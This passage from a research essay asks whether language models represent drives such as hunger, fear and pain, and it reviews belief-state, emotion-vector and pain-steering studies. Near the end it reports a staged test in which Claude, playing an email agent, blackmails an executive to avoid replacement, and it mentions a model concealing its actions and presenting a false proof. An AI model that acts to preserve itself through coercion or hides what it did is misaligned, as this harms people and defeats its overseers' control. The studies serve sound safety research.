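His hunger might change before the next sentence, so the probability that he will be hungry then is lower, at 0.857 × 0.95 + 0.143 × 0.05 = 0.821. The forecast for the next sentence is therefore 0.821 × 0.30 + 0.179 × 0.05 = 0.255. The reader can repeat these steps after every sentence.

| Sentences so far | Belief that he is hungry now | Chance that the next sentence mentions food |
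|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.175 |
| Food | 0.857 | 0.255 |
| No food | 0.424 | 0.158 |
| Food, then no food | 0.772 | 0.236 |
| No food, then food | 0.820 | 0.247 |
| Food twice | 0.965 | 0.280 |
| A long run without food | 0.125 | 0.091 |

When he mentions food in one of two sentences, the forecast depends on which one, because a more recent mention is better evidence of whether he is hungry now. A predictor that only counted mentions would therefore be slightly less accurate than the best possible predictor. The estimated probability that he is hungry never reaches zero, however long he goes without mentioning food, because he could have become hungry a sentence ago.

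How much is it worth to know whether he is hungry? Let H(p) be the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no event with probability p. If someone told the reader the writer's state before each sentence, the uncertainty about whether it mentions food would fall by

H(0.175) − ½H(0.30) − ½H(0.05) = 0.669 − 0.441 − 0.143 = 0.085 bits

At 20 tokens a sentence, this comes to about 0.004 bits a token. A model gains less, because it isn't given the state and has to rely on the earlier sentences. One earlier sentence reduces the uncertainty by only 0.006 bits, and any number of them could reduce it by at most 0.068 bits.

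### What the example requires of a predictor

An optimal predictor of this writer must contain enough information to work out how likely he is to be hungry, and it must allow for his hunger coming and going. After three sentences in a row about food, it would need six sentences without food to lower its probability that he is hungry below one half. A predictor that treated hunger as permanent would need 18. Treating hunger as permanent would be right for the writers in Andreas's toy encyclopedia, who never change type.

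Training therefore rewards more than a fixed label in this case. The best predictor has an estimate of hunger that rises and falls and changes its forecasts. This is close to a functional model of hunger, although it covers only one effect of hunger and doesn't require the predictor to be hungry itself. Real letters also describe meals, so if people write less about food after eating, an optimal predictor has to lower its estimate when the writer eats.

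The model also doesn't need anything that a researcher would recognise as hunger. In this example, the forecast probability that food comes up next is always 0.05 plus a quarter of the probability that the man will be hungry in the next sentence. A model that tracked only the probability of food would have the same information as one that tracked the probability of hunger. A linear probe couldn't distinguish the two probabilities, because each is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. As with the feverish man, a researcher would need a case that separates hunger from its usual signs, such as a starving man who has promised himself not to mention food until he reaches the second page.

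A model also can't distinguish two states that have the same effects on text. Suppose homesickness lasts as long as hunger, a homesick man mentions his mother's cooking exactly as often as a hungry man mentions food, and nothing else in their writing differs. A model that represents both states as hunger can then predict their text perfectly. Real homesickness and hunger differ in other ways, so a model may be able to distinguish them. It is less likely to distinguish an honest hungry man from a swindler who studies and closely copies hungry men's letters asking for money, at least until the money arrives, when their writing may start to differ.

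The theorem by Liu and colleagues relates a model's internal activity to the probabilities of hidden concepts. It adds little assurance in this example because it applies only when the text leaves almost no doubt about those concepts. After one mention of food, there is still a 0.143 chance that the likelier state is the wrong one.

### Small gains

A saving of 0.004 bits a token could easily be too small for a model to learn to represent hunger. If hunger affected the writing in only one document in a thousand, the saving would average about 0.000004 bits a token over the whole training text. That alone might not justify the capacity required. But a mechanism for tracking a slowly changing preoccupation would also help predict text affected by grief, money troubles or love, so a model might learn one mechanism for all of them and then need little extra capacity to represent hunger.

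There is some theoretical reason to think that training picks up small regularities. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) imagine a checker, a small network that reads k tokens at a time and flags passages that look wrong. They prove that if the checker flags the model's text more often than real text by a margin ε, a larger model could reduce the loss by at least ε²/4k per token. Their procedure trains slightly larger networks until the loss stops falling by that much. Then no checker up to a chosen size can achieve a margin greater than ε, even though training uses no information about what the checkers look for.

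Suppose a checker looks for passages in which someone still craves food after a full meal. It reads 200 tokens at a time and flags 10% of the model's passages but none of the real ones. The guaranteed reduction in loss from fixing this fault would be 0.1² / 800, or about 0.00001 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A fault that a reader would notice in one passage out of ten might therefore add almost nothing to the model's training loss.

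Cao and Vempala's result applies to recurrent networks and assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each size, which real training may not do. It also concerns only the model's output. A model could pass every check without an internal quantity for hunger if the people in its letters lose interest in food at the right time.

### The good regulator theorem

People sometimes cite a different theorem to argue that a successful system must contain a model of its surroundings. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, but they proved a weaker claim than the title states.

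Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that responds to a system's state so as to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. They called a regulator a "model" of a system if its responses depend on the system's states in this fixed way.

The theorem sets a low standard for what counts as a model. Suppose a landlady brings her lodger soup whenever he looks pale and leaves him alone otherwise. If this is the best she can do, her rule counts as a model of him, though it has only two entries and includes nothing about his stomach or blood sugar and no memory of yesterday. Even a regulator that always does the same thing would qualify if the system always needs the same response. A more complicated regulator might do just as well while choosing at random between equally good responses, but the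 theorem doesn't cover that case.

The theorem also applies only to regulators, and a base model in training doesn't regulate anyone. The landlady can see that her lodger is pale, but the model has to infer his condition from his words. Shalizi and Crutchfield's result is more relevant to that problem, and it requires only that the model distinguish histories with different futures.

### Belief states in trained transformers

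A theorem about optimal predictors doesn't show what real networks learn. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on symbols from hidden Markov models. They had designed these processes, so they could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state after any sequence, as in the table for the hungry writer.

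One process had three hidden states. A belief about them is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state and the centre represents equal odds. The beliefs that arise from different histories form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues used 20% of the data to fit a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's last layer to the correct beliefs, and the map reproduced the fractal on the remaining 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted the map again, the new map put every point at the centre.

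Another of their processes is more informative about drives. It produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. A model could therefore discard the first bit and predict the second just as well, but it would then be unable to predict the third. Hunger, too, often makes no difference to the next word but affects later ones, as it did after the words "I keep" in the letter to Anna.

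The trained transformer kept the distinction. Shai and colleagues compared distances between points in its internal activity with distances between the correct beliefs and found an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. Comparing the same activity with the correct next-symbol predictions gave an R² of only 0.31. The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, so a researcher who probed one layer at a time could have missed them.

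Shai and colleagues note that the theory applies directly to a recurrent network, which has to carry everything it will need from one token to the next. Its implications for a transformer are much less obvious. Accurate prediction doesn't require a linear representation either, since another researcher has chosen a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The optimality result therefore doesn't explain why training seems to favour linear representations. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the transformer updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

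Letters involve at least two people, each with drives. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied a process in which two artificial agents respond to each other's outputs, somewhat as the man and Anna respond to each other's letters. A transformer trained on the resulting sequences represented a belief about each agent's hidden state, and a linear probe recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. The agents were simple mathematical devices, but the result shows that a network can represent two agents' states separately even when each influences the other.

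### From toy processes to language

The largest of these processes have only a handful of hidden states and symbols. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that for natural language, a complete belief would have more dimensions than a transformer's internal activity, so a model would have to compress it. That compression might remove information about a writer's hunger.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models, with no further training, with 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, in sequences like "F Q V F Q". The models had to work out the process from the prompt, and their predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before levelling off. They then trained linear probes to recover the correct belief about the hidden state. Across 40 processes, the best layer's R² ranged from 0.83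 to 0.99.

They also tested whether the models use these beliefs. Replacing the belief in a model's activity with an unrelated one made its predictions much worse, while other edits to the same part of the activity barely affected their accuracy. Yet for most of the processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only about as well as a rule that uses the last three to five letters, even though its activity contained better information than its output reflected.

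The experiment closest to the hungry writer example is in Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026). He had a small Google model write 400,000 short documents. At every token, he pushed the model's internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions, which subtly changed its choice of words. The directions were arranged in a ring, and from one token to the next the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on the text alone.

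The new model only partly tracked the hidden direction. Its best layer had an R² of 0.49 with the ideal belief, and the probe identified the current direction correctly 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer who knew exactly how Jerpelea had made the text would be right 76.2% of the time, and random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Much of this success didn't depend on learning how the directions follow one another. Jerpelea trained another model on documents in which the hidden direction jumped to any of the other seven at random. When he tested this model on the original documents, its R² was still 0.41. It could recognise each direction from the words, but training on random jumps wouldn't have taught it the ring. For hunger, the equivalent would be a model that detects hunger in a passage without having learned that a meal tends to come between being hungry and being fed.

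But the model trained on the ring did learn something about the order. Jerpelea averaged its activity for each of the eight directions, using only text from before the first change so that traces of an earlier direction couldn't affect the result. He then tried all 2,520 ways of arranging eight items in a ring, and the true order fitted best. A model can evidently learn from ordinary-looking prose which hidden states follow which.

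Jerpelea estimates that the hidden direction contributed about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token. That is roughly 17 to 34 times the most that knowing the hungry writer's state could contribute. The comparison is rough, because his variable changed every 20 tokens on average, while the writer's hunger lasts about 20 sentences and gives the reader more time to notice it. Still, a model with 110 million parameters only partly learned a signal much stronger than the toy writer's hunger. This result comes from one small model, and a larger one trained for longer might do better.

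None of this shows that models form such beliefs about the hidden variables in ordinary text, which no experimenter put there. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for such beliefs in a large pretrained model. The method breaks the model's activity down into many features, groups related ones and checks whether each group has the triangular shape that beliefs about a few hidden states would produce. In tests, only one group both helped to predict the text and had the expected effect when it was changed.

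### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The experiments so far suggest that networks often learn more than the next token requires. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a network can predict extremely well without learning the principle behind its data in a reusable form.

Researchers simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then briefly trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the correct forces for a small share of the positions. If the model's internal representations had been organised around Newtonian mechanics, it should have learned this task easily.

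Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predicted forces, and it returned nonsense instead of Newton's law. For one sample of solar systems, the formula was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. Each of the five samples produced a different formula, and three didn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the researchers applied it to a model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities.

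This test may be a little unfair. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but a heavier planet is also harder to move, so its mass hardly affects its orbit. The transformer needs the mass to calculate the force, but a list of positions gives little information about it, and even an optimal predictor of orbits wouldn't need it. But this doesn't explain why the transformer also failed to learn how the force varies with distance.

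A model can predict orbits from recent positions and the usual shapes of orbits, as Kepler did before anyone knew the law of gravity. It could likewise predict the hungry man's letter from patterns in many hungry people's letters, without representing a general process that connects eating, hunger and choice. To test whether the model represents such a process, a researcher could show it a few letters labeled with the hours since each writer's last meal, then ask it to estimate the hours for other letters. If it had a functional model of hunger, it should need very few examples to estimate them well.

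In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on sequences of moves by a marker on a line of up to five positions. The marker moves left, moves right or stays put, and it can't go past either end. This is surprisingly close to a drive, since a store of energy that meals fill and time drains would behave in much the same way. On the five-position line, every network's top prediction was always a legal move.

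The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks on a few labelled sequences. A network that relied on position should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 with five positions, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78. Training on moves had raised the transformer's score from 0.27, but making perfectly legal moves didn't require it to track the marker's position reliably.

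Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello, then had it reconstruct the board. When the model got the board wrong, its version often allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. In tests on new tasks, the models also tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves alike. Such boards lead to different games later, so an optimal predictor would have to distinguish them.

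This seems to contradict the three-bit experiment, in which the transformer retained a bit that didn't affect the next symbol. Two differences could explain the discrepancy. First, the three-bit process has only 36 distinct beliefs, whereas Othello has an enormous number of boards. Second, Vafa and colleagues tested what a model uses when it learns a new task, not whether the information is present somewhere inside it. Other researchers have read the Othello board from a model's internal activity. A probe could therefore find a representation of the man's hunger in a model that doesn't use it when his circumstances become unfamiliar.

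The Othello result suggests that a model predicting the letter might represent two men the same way if they would write the same next sentence, such as one who is hungry and one who has just eaten but is describing his neighbour's dinner out of politeness. It would distinguish them only when their letters began to differ.

### Stories written on an empty stomach

This depends on how much drives change real writing, and the probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 in the example are invented. An experiment that the psychologists John Atkinson and David McClelland published in 1948 comes closer to measuring the effect. They asked people to write stories about pictures, some of which suggested food. Some of the writers had not eaten for 16 hours, while others had just had breakfast.

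The hungry writers invented stories about getting food and going without it, though nobody had asked them to describe their own condition. A writer's hunger can evidently influence what happens to his characters, so the earlier contrast between a starving character and a well-fed novelist is less sharp than it seemed. A predictor of fiction would do somewhat better if it also estimated how hungry the novelist is.

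Hunger also affects a story's plot. A model that represented only the link between hunger and food words would miss the difference between a character enjoying dinner and one trying to find food. The second story has a goal, an obstacle and an action, and a predictor has to get all three right over several sentences.

However, the experiment compared groups of people, and a difference between groups can be far too small to show whether a particular writer is hungry. The pictures also made hunger unusually likely to show in the writing, whereas a hungry accountant filling in a tax form may leave no sign of it. The result shows that real hunger can affect what people write, but not how often it does so in the books and websites that language models learn from.

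A language model could help replace the invented figure of 0.085 bits a sentence with a measured one. A researcher could collect stories from people whose last meal was at a known time and put a line stating that time in front of each story. She would then measure how much lower a model's loss on each story is with its own line than with a line from someone else's story. The difference would estimate, in bits, how much this model's predictions improve when it is given the time since the writer last ate. A better model's predictions might improve more with the same line.

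### Scoring ambition

Atkinson and McClelland's group soon found that arousing people's wish to achieve something also changed their stories. Psychologists then developed rules for scoring such stories. A sentence counts towards achievement if, for instance, a character wants to do something exceptionally well, and towards power if a character wants to influence or impress others. Scoring by hand is slow, so researchers have since trained software, including language models, to reproduce human readers' scores.

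This supports the earlier suggestion that ambition shows up in text more readily than hunger does. Readers can agree on rules for finding ambition, and a network can learn from their scores. But the network learns to find ambition in a story, and the story's author may be less ambitious than the characters. The network also learns from human labels, whereas a model trained to predict the next token has to learn to detect ambition without them.

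Atkinson's later work bears directly on whether a label is enough. People's scores varied widely from one story to the next, which seemed to count against the method. In 1977 he and two colleagues published computer simulations of people writing a series of stories. In their model, expressing a motive weakens it for a while and lets others take over. A simulated person with strong ambition might therefore write about success in one story and friendship in the next, but would still write more about success over the whole series than someone less ambitious.

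If real writers are like this, a psychologist can rank people by ambition by adding up their scores, but a model would predict the next story better by keeping track of which motives the writer has just expressed.

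## What has been found inside language models

If a model keeps track of what a writer wants, its internal activity should show some trace of it. Sofroniew and colleagues did what is probably the most thorough search of this kind so far, building representations of 171 emotions from the activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their results apply directly to fear, which is both an emotion and a drive, but only by analogy to hunger and ambition.

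### Making a vector for an emotion

The researchers started with a list of words such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "desperate", and treated each one the same way.

1. They had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. For the whole list, this comes to about 205,000 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms.
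2. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. For each story they averaged this activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across the different emotions. This cancels whatever the stories have in common, such as having a character and a plot.
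4. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the main directions in which it varied, enough to account for half of the variance. They then removed from the emotion's vector anything that lay along those directions.

The result is a long list of numbers for each emotion, called an emotion vector. To measure how active "desperate" is at a word in a new text, a researcher multiplies the model's activity at that word by the vector, number by number, and adds up the products. Most of the published results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

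This recipe would work for many concepts besides emotions, including hunger and fatigue, which Sofroniew and colleagues presume the model represents but did not study. They chose emotions because assistants often express enthusiasm or concern but seldom mention bodily states outside role-play, and they don't claim that emotions are represented more strongly than hunger or physical soreness. A hunger vector would probably be easy to make, but it would show only that the model has the concept of hunger. The interesting results are therefore about what the vectors respond to and what they change.

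### Doses, dimensions and preferences

The Tylenol message, in which a cheerful user reports an overdose, comes from a set of tests that change only a number. As the dose rises towards a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active just before the Assistant replies and the "calm" vector becomes less active. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams layer by layer. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference in the "terrified" vector, but the difference grows in later layers, where the model has combined the dose with the user's remark that his pain is gone. Since the two messages share every other word, frightening vocabulary can't explain the difference, and the model must be using information about the drug.

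The vectors also resemble one another in roughly the way human emotions do. The main axis runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and accounts for 26% of the variance. A second axis separates calm states from intense ones and accounts for 15%. Psychologists call these dimensions valence and arousal. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, positions on the first axis correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and positions on the second with their ratings of arousal at 0.66.

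The valence and arousal axes reveal little about drives. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, but fear makes a person run and anger makes him fight. Zare points out that a map of valence and arousal can't separate many emotions that feel about equally good or bad. A model could represent both axes without representing what a frightened person does next.

The preference experiment comes closer to what a drive does. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between every pair in both orders. They converted the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted scored 2,465, and helping with the fraud scored 583. An activity's score correlated positively with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and negatively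 with how strongly it activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

They then steered the model by adding an emotion vector to its internal activations while it read the words of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points raises an even chance of winning to 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it to 15%. Across 35 emotions, vectors that correlated more strongly with preference in the first experiment also tended to shift it more in the second (r = 0.85).

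The vectors affect choices, but the researchers added them to the words that describe an activity, where they might work much like adjectives. A model that reads "format data into tables" with the bliss vector added may represent the task as more attractive, without being in a blissful state when it chooses.

A later result also makes the link between pleasant emotions and preference less certain. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview and other models, in which the emotions activated by preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the measurements reflected engagement with a task more than pleasure in it.

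### The emotion of the moment

Sofroniew and colleagues' most important finding for drives is that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words. The vectors do not, by themselves, keep a running record of how any particular person feels, including the Assistant.

For example, suppose a user writes that he has lost his job after fifteen years. While the model reads his message, its activity mostly reflects the emotion in it. The "loving" vector then rises at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, as it did for all eight messages in this test. Activity at that colon predicted the emotional content of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). If Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions for a while and may return to the Assistant's when the story ends.

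The model does carry some emotional context forward. In another test, a user says his marriage has been going really well or really badly, then describes tomorrow's anniversary party in the same words either way. In the early layers, the two versions look almost the same during the description of the party. In the late layers, the "happy" vector stays higher in the version about the good marriage, and the gap is large again when the Assistant is about to reply.

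Sofroniew and colleagues think the model can still keep track of people's emotional states over a long text by attending to the activity that earlier tokens produced. In the letter to Anna, a vector for hunger might therefore be active at the onions, fade while the man discusses chapter four, and become active again when he smells the plate on the stairs. In between, the model would still predict his words as those of a hungry man, provided that it attended to the days of tea whenever they were relevant.

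A researcher who watched only the hunger vector could therefore wrongly conclude that the man stopped being hungry at the start of chapter four.

Of the four senses of representing a drive, the emotion vectors best support the first, the concept. The same "afraid" vector applies to a character in a novel, a user in danger and the Assistant. The second sense has some support too. Zare notes that Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate representations for the speaker's emotion and the other person's, so the model can distinguish "I am afraid" from "you are afraid". But these representations belong to the roles of speaker and listener, which people swap at every turn. The model still has to identify the man speaking on page five as the one who was frightened on page one.

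A few observations point towards the third sense, a functional model. When Claude repeatedly failed at a programming task, Sofroniew and colleagues saw activation of the "desperate" vector rise after each failure and subside once the tests passed. A need that builds up until something meets it would produce this pattern. But the model could also produce it by rereading the failures each time, so the pattern doesn't show that the vector carries the pressure from one attempt to the next. None of these results shows that the system has a drive of its own.

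### Emotions or situations

Peiris argues that the "desperate" vector may not represent desperation at all. The model may instead represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched, which the vectors pick up because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with "desperate" would then act on a stand-in for the model's representation of the situation. A researcher who measured only emotions would also miss any part of the model's activity at right angles to all 171 vectors.

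In one of Peiris's examples, Claude Mythos Preview tries to prove something that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector rises during the genuine attempts, drops when the model settles on a trivial trick, and spikes again when it doubts the trick will work. Then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rise while the model confidently presents an incorrect proof. Peiris finds satisfaction with a wrong answer hard to explain if the vectors are functional emotions, since the model has achieved nothing. This part of the argument seems weak, because people are often satisfied with wrong proofs they believe are right, and a functional model of satisfaction should follow what the character believes.

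Peiris proposes a better test, which is to apply the emotion vectors to episodes in which the model conceals what it has done. Anthropic's published analysis of those episodes instead split the model's activity into many separate features, and found features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. If activity along the emotion vectors doesn't change while those features are active, the vectors are missing something that matters for behaviour.

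The dispute matters less for drives than for emotions. Suppose the model has no representation of desperation but does represent "someone who needs something and has not found a way to get it", and this representation fades when the person finds one. It would then have much of what a functional model of hunger requires, though it would still have to distinguish a man who has found some bread from one who has eaten it.

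### How much is already in the words

A more modest reading is that the arrangement of emotion concepts inside a model reflects which words people use together. Stories about grief mention funerals and empty chairs even if nobody says "grief", so a system that tracks only which words occur together will place grief near loneliness and far from joy. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, and they expect that a simple model of word associations might have a similar structure.

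Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much such associations can capture. He used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". He represented each story by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

The original stories weren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. On topics he had held back for testing, the averaged vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Vectors built from the twelve emotion words alone, without any stories, were still right 28% to 33% of the time. Stories in which the word "desperate" is banned evidently still contain other words associated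 with desperation. The example that Sofroniew and colleagues print for that emotion is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife.

Barenholtz's result undermines some of the evidence that the vectors encode more than vocabulary. It doesn't explain the Tylenol results, and he says that averaged word vectors can't test scenarios where only a quantity changes. They can't test steering either, because they involve no computation to steer. They show that this much was available without processing context, but not that a language model gets its emotion vectors the same way.

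Steering counters one part of the deflationary case by showing that the model uses the information in the vector, or something close to it. Zare compares the evidence with four standards that the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for representations of belief, and finds that the standard of use is the best supported. But the causal influence shown so far is of a fairly weak kind, since nobody has shown a single vector changing attention, memory and readiness to act together, as fear does.

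Zare adds that another standard, accuracy, has no direct equivalent for emotions, because an emotion isn't true or false. Accuracy does apply to attributed drives, since an attribution can be wrong, as in the case of the swindler.

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) mapped what they call emotion circuits, the attention heads and neurons that play a role in emotional expression. Such work can show how a model makes a sentence sound angry or sad, but a drive can shape text without being expressed. For example, a proud man who needs to borrow money may write a cheerful letter about train times while looking for a way to ask.

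### Pain, without much of a body

No comparable study of hunger or thirst seems to exist. The list of emotions includes "proud" and "inspired", which often go with ambition, but neither is a wish for a particular post. Pain is the closest thing to a bodily drive that researchers have examined directly. Like hunger, it signals that something is wrong with an animal's body and pushes the animal to act.

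Tagliabue and colleagues built their pain direction much as Anthropic built the emotion vectors. They took the difference between a model's average activity on 100 sentences about pain and its average activity on 100 control sentences about things like fear, anger and sunlight on the skin. The pain sentences covered injury as well as humiliation, grief, repeated failure and acting against one's values.

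Barenholtz repeated this analysis too. His word vectors ranked a painful sentence above a control sentence 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the language models. The word vectors also placed painless injuries well below painful ones, so passing that control no longer looks like good evidence of anything beyond vocabulary. The proposed control for hunger, a description of a banquet by someone too full to eat, might have the same weakness, since word vectors could pick up on "full" and "couldn't manage another bite". The word vectors often confused intense positive experiences with pain, and the language models were clearly better at separating the two.

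Tagliabue and colleagues responded with a test that static word vectors fail. They wrote 420 short conversations, some in which a user insults, rejects or threatens the model and others in which the user is suffering. In all 25 models, the pain direction was more active when the harm was aimed at the model than when the user was suffering, by about one standard deviation on average. In four sets of static word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. When the user aimed the same insults at himself ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot"), the rise above neutral conversations was about half as large.

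The researchers note that, because they read the activity just before the model's reply, the direction might represent the pain of whoever speaks next, the Assistant's pain as a character, or something about the network itself. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* reports mixed results from measuring the pain direction in every layer of three models, using 20 insults and threats aimed at the assistant, a coworker or the user. In the largest model, harm to the assistant scored clearly highest in 15 of 64 layers, mostly early ones. In the late layers of all three models, harm to other people usually scored higher.

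The same study found that first-person sentences about being in pain activate the direction about twice as strongly as matched sentences about someone else in pain. Pronouns explain only a small part of this difference. The direction therefore carries some information about who is in pain, as a representation of an attributed state should, but it mostly represents pain in general.

Of the 21 kinds of conversation Tagliabue and colleagues tested, those in which a user has a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone scored lowest on the pain direction, below casual chat. When they steered models with this direction during neutral sentences about drawers and forms, the models wrote about being worthless, lonely or a failure, and almost never about their bodies. This held even for a second version of the direction that favours words such as "burning" and "excruciating".

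Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that bodily pain may play a smaller part in the training text, or be of little use to a system without a body. The conversations were also a poor place to look for it, because they had a user in bodily pain talking to an assistant without a body. The result suggests that someone looking for hunger with a direction built from many kinds of wanting could end up with one that mostly represents loneliness and money.

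A drive should also push towards whatever ends it. Tagliabue and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models after training them to stop denying that they have feelings. Each model could press one button described as relieving its pain or another that flips a switch connected to nothing. Without steering, the 32-billion-parameter model pressed the relief button 86% of the time. Steering with the pain direction lowered this to 56%, while steering with random directions lowered it only to 81%.

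Models were more likely to stop pressing when a press really switched off the steering. This is weak evidence of relief, because the effect was almost as large when the steering was in a random direction. Pain steering changed other choices, mostly for the worse, and often made the model pick a destructive button over a harmless one.

One possible explanation is that the direction represents inescapable pain. Animals that can't avoid a shock sometimes stop trying, even when an exit later opens, and the steered models' talk of worthlessness would fit that. Another is that steering simply disrupts the model's decisions. When asked which button was better and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions in 52% of cases. Nobody has yet shown that increasing this direction makes a model write or choose like someone who wants the pain to stop.

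### Choosing between two zones

Relief does appear in a related experiment. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) built a direction that runs from unpleasant states (distress, frustration, dread and weariness) to pleasant ones. Weariness is close to fatigue, but they pooled the four unpleasant states, so we can't draw conclusions about weariness alone from their results.

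The researchers then gave models two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. With no steering, a model wrote six short passages about being in each zone. The researchers had it process the finished text again, adding the direction only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue.

The text was the same every time. Only the stored activity from earlier tokens, which a transformer uses to process later ones, differed. In five of the seven models, this difference reliably shifted the choice. The more pleasant the steering had been, the more the model favoured that zone. The result supports the idea that a model can recover an earlier emotional state by attending to earlier tokens, and shows that the state need not be recorded in the text.

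But the record seems to be about the zone. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and when the researchers asked which zone a third person, who had been to neither, would choose. If the model had stored how it felt during a visit, it should have distinguished its own visits from other people's. It seems to have stored something more like a favorable judgment of Zone K7. The shifts in preference that Sofroniew and colleagues produced could have the same explanation.

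In a final experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, a tool for changing an "adjustment" to its own activity, without telling it what the adjustment did. The model regularly removed unpleasant steering, more often when it was stronger and significantly more often than it removed random steering. It did not tend to add pleasant steering. This is the best sign of relief-seeking in these studies, though it comes from one model and from a mixture of unpleasant states.

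### What prediction alone provides

Most of these experiments used post-trained models, so they can't by themselves show what learning to predict text produces. The evidence from base models is mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion vectors come from pre-training and that post-training changes when they are active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training made the "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" vectors more active and the "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" vectors less active.

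Eleven of the 25 models in the pain study were base models. The pain direction separated pain from the controls about as well in them as in the others, and steering with it produced the same progression from vague discomfort to self-loathing. Training a model to predict text seems to be enough for it to learn a general representation of pain and use it when it writes.

The link to choice, by contrast, seems to appear mostly after pretraining. Berg and Kaiser ran the experiment with the zones on released versions of OLMo-2-32B from several stages of its training. The hidden steering had almost no effect on the base model's choice. It had a small effect after the model had learned from example answers, and most of the effect appeared in the next stage, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers.

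This might mean that a base model represents which states are pleasant without connecting them to what people then choose. But the test puts a base model at a disadvantage, because it has learned only to predict what follows from the text, and the visible text gives no reason to prefer either zone. It may also be worse at answering questions in a conversation. A fairer test would put the reason in a story. For example, a character who was miserable in one boarding house and happy in another could return to town with a suitcase, and the model would have to write which door he knocks on.

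## How a modelled drive comes to steer what a system does

When a model writes which door the man knocks on, it only adds a line to a story. But when the model writes as the Assistant, software may carry out the commands it writes, such as a command to send an email. A drive that the model attributes to a character can then affect the world outside the text, in four steps.

1. Something in the context implies a drive. For example, a memo says that a worker will lose his post on Friday, so he probably wants to keep it.
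2. The model attributes the drive to the character whose words it is writing, because people in that position write differently.
3. That character is the Assistant, perhaps because the memo is about replacing the Assistant.
4. The Assistant's words operate tools, such as an email account or a programmer's command line.

None of these steps requires the model to have a drive of its own. A base model may already infer and attribute hunger when it continues the letter to Anna. Post-training adds a character who answers nearly every user, and developers add the tools.

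### Blackmail in a staged shutdown

Sofroniew and colleagues observed most of this route in a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model played Alex, an AI that handles email at an invented company. Alex could learn from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it, and that the chief technology officer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Alex used the affair to blackmail him.

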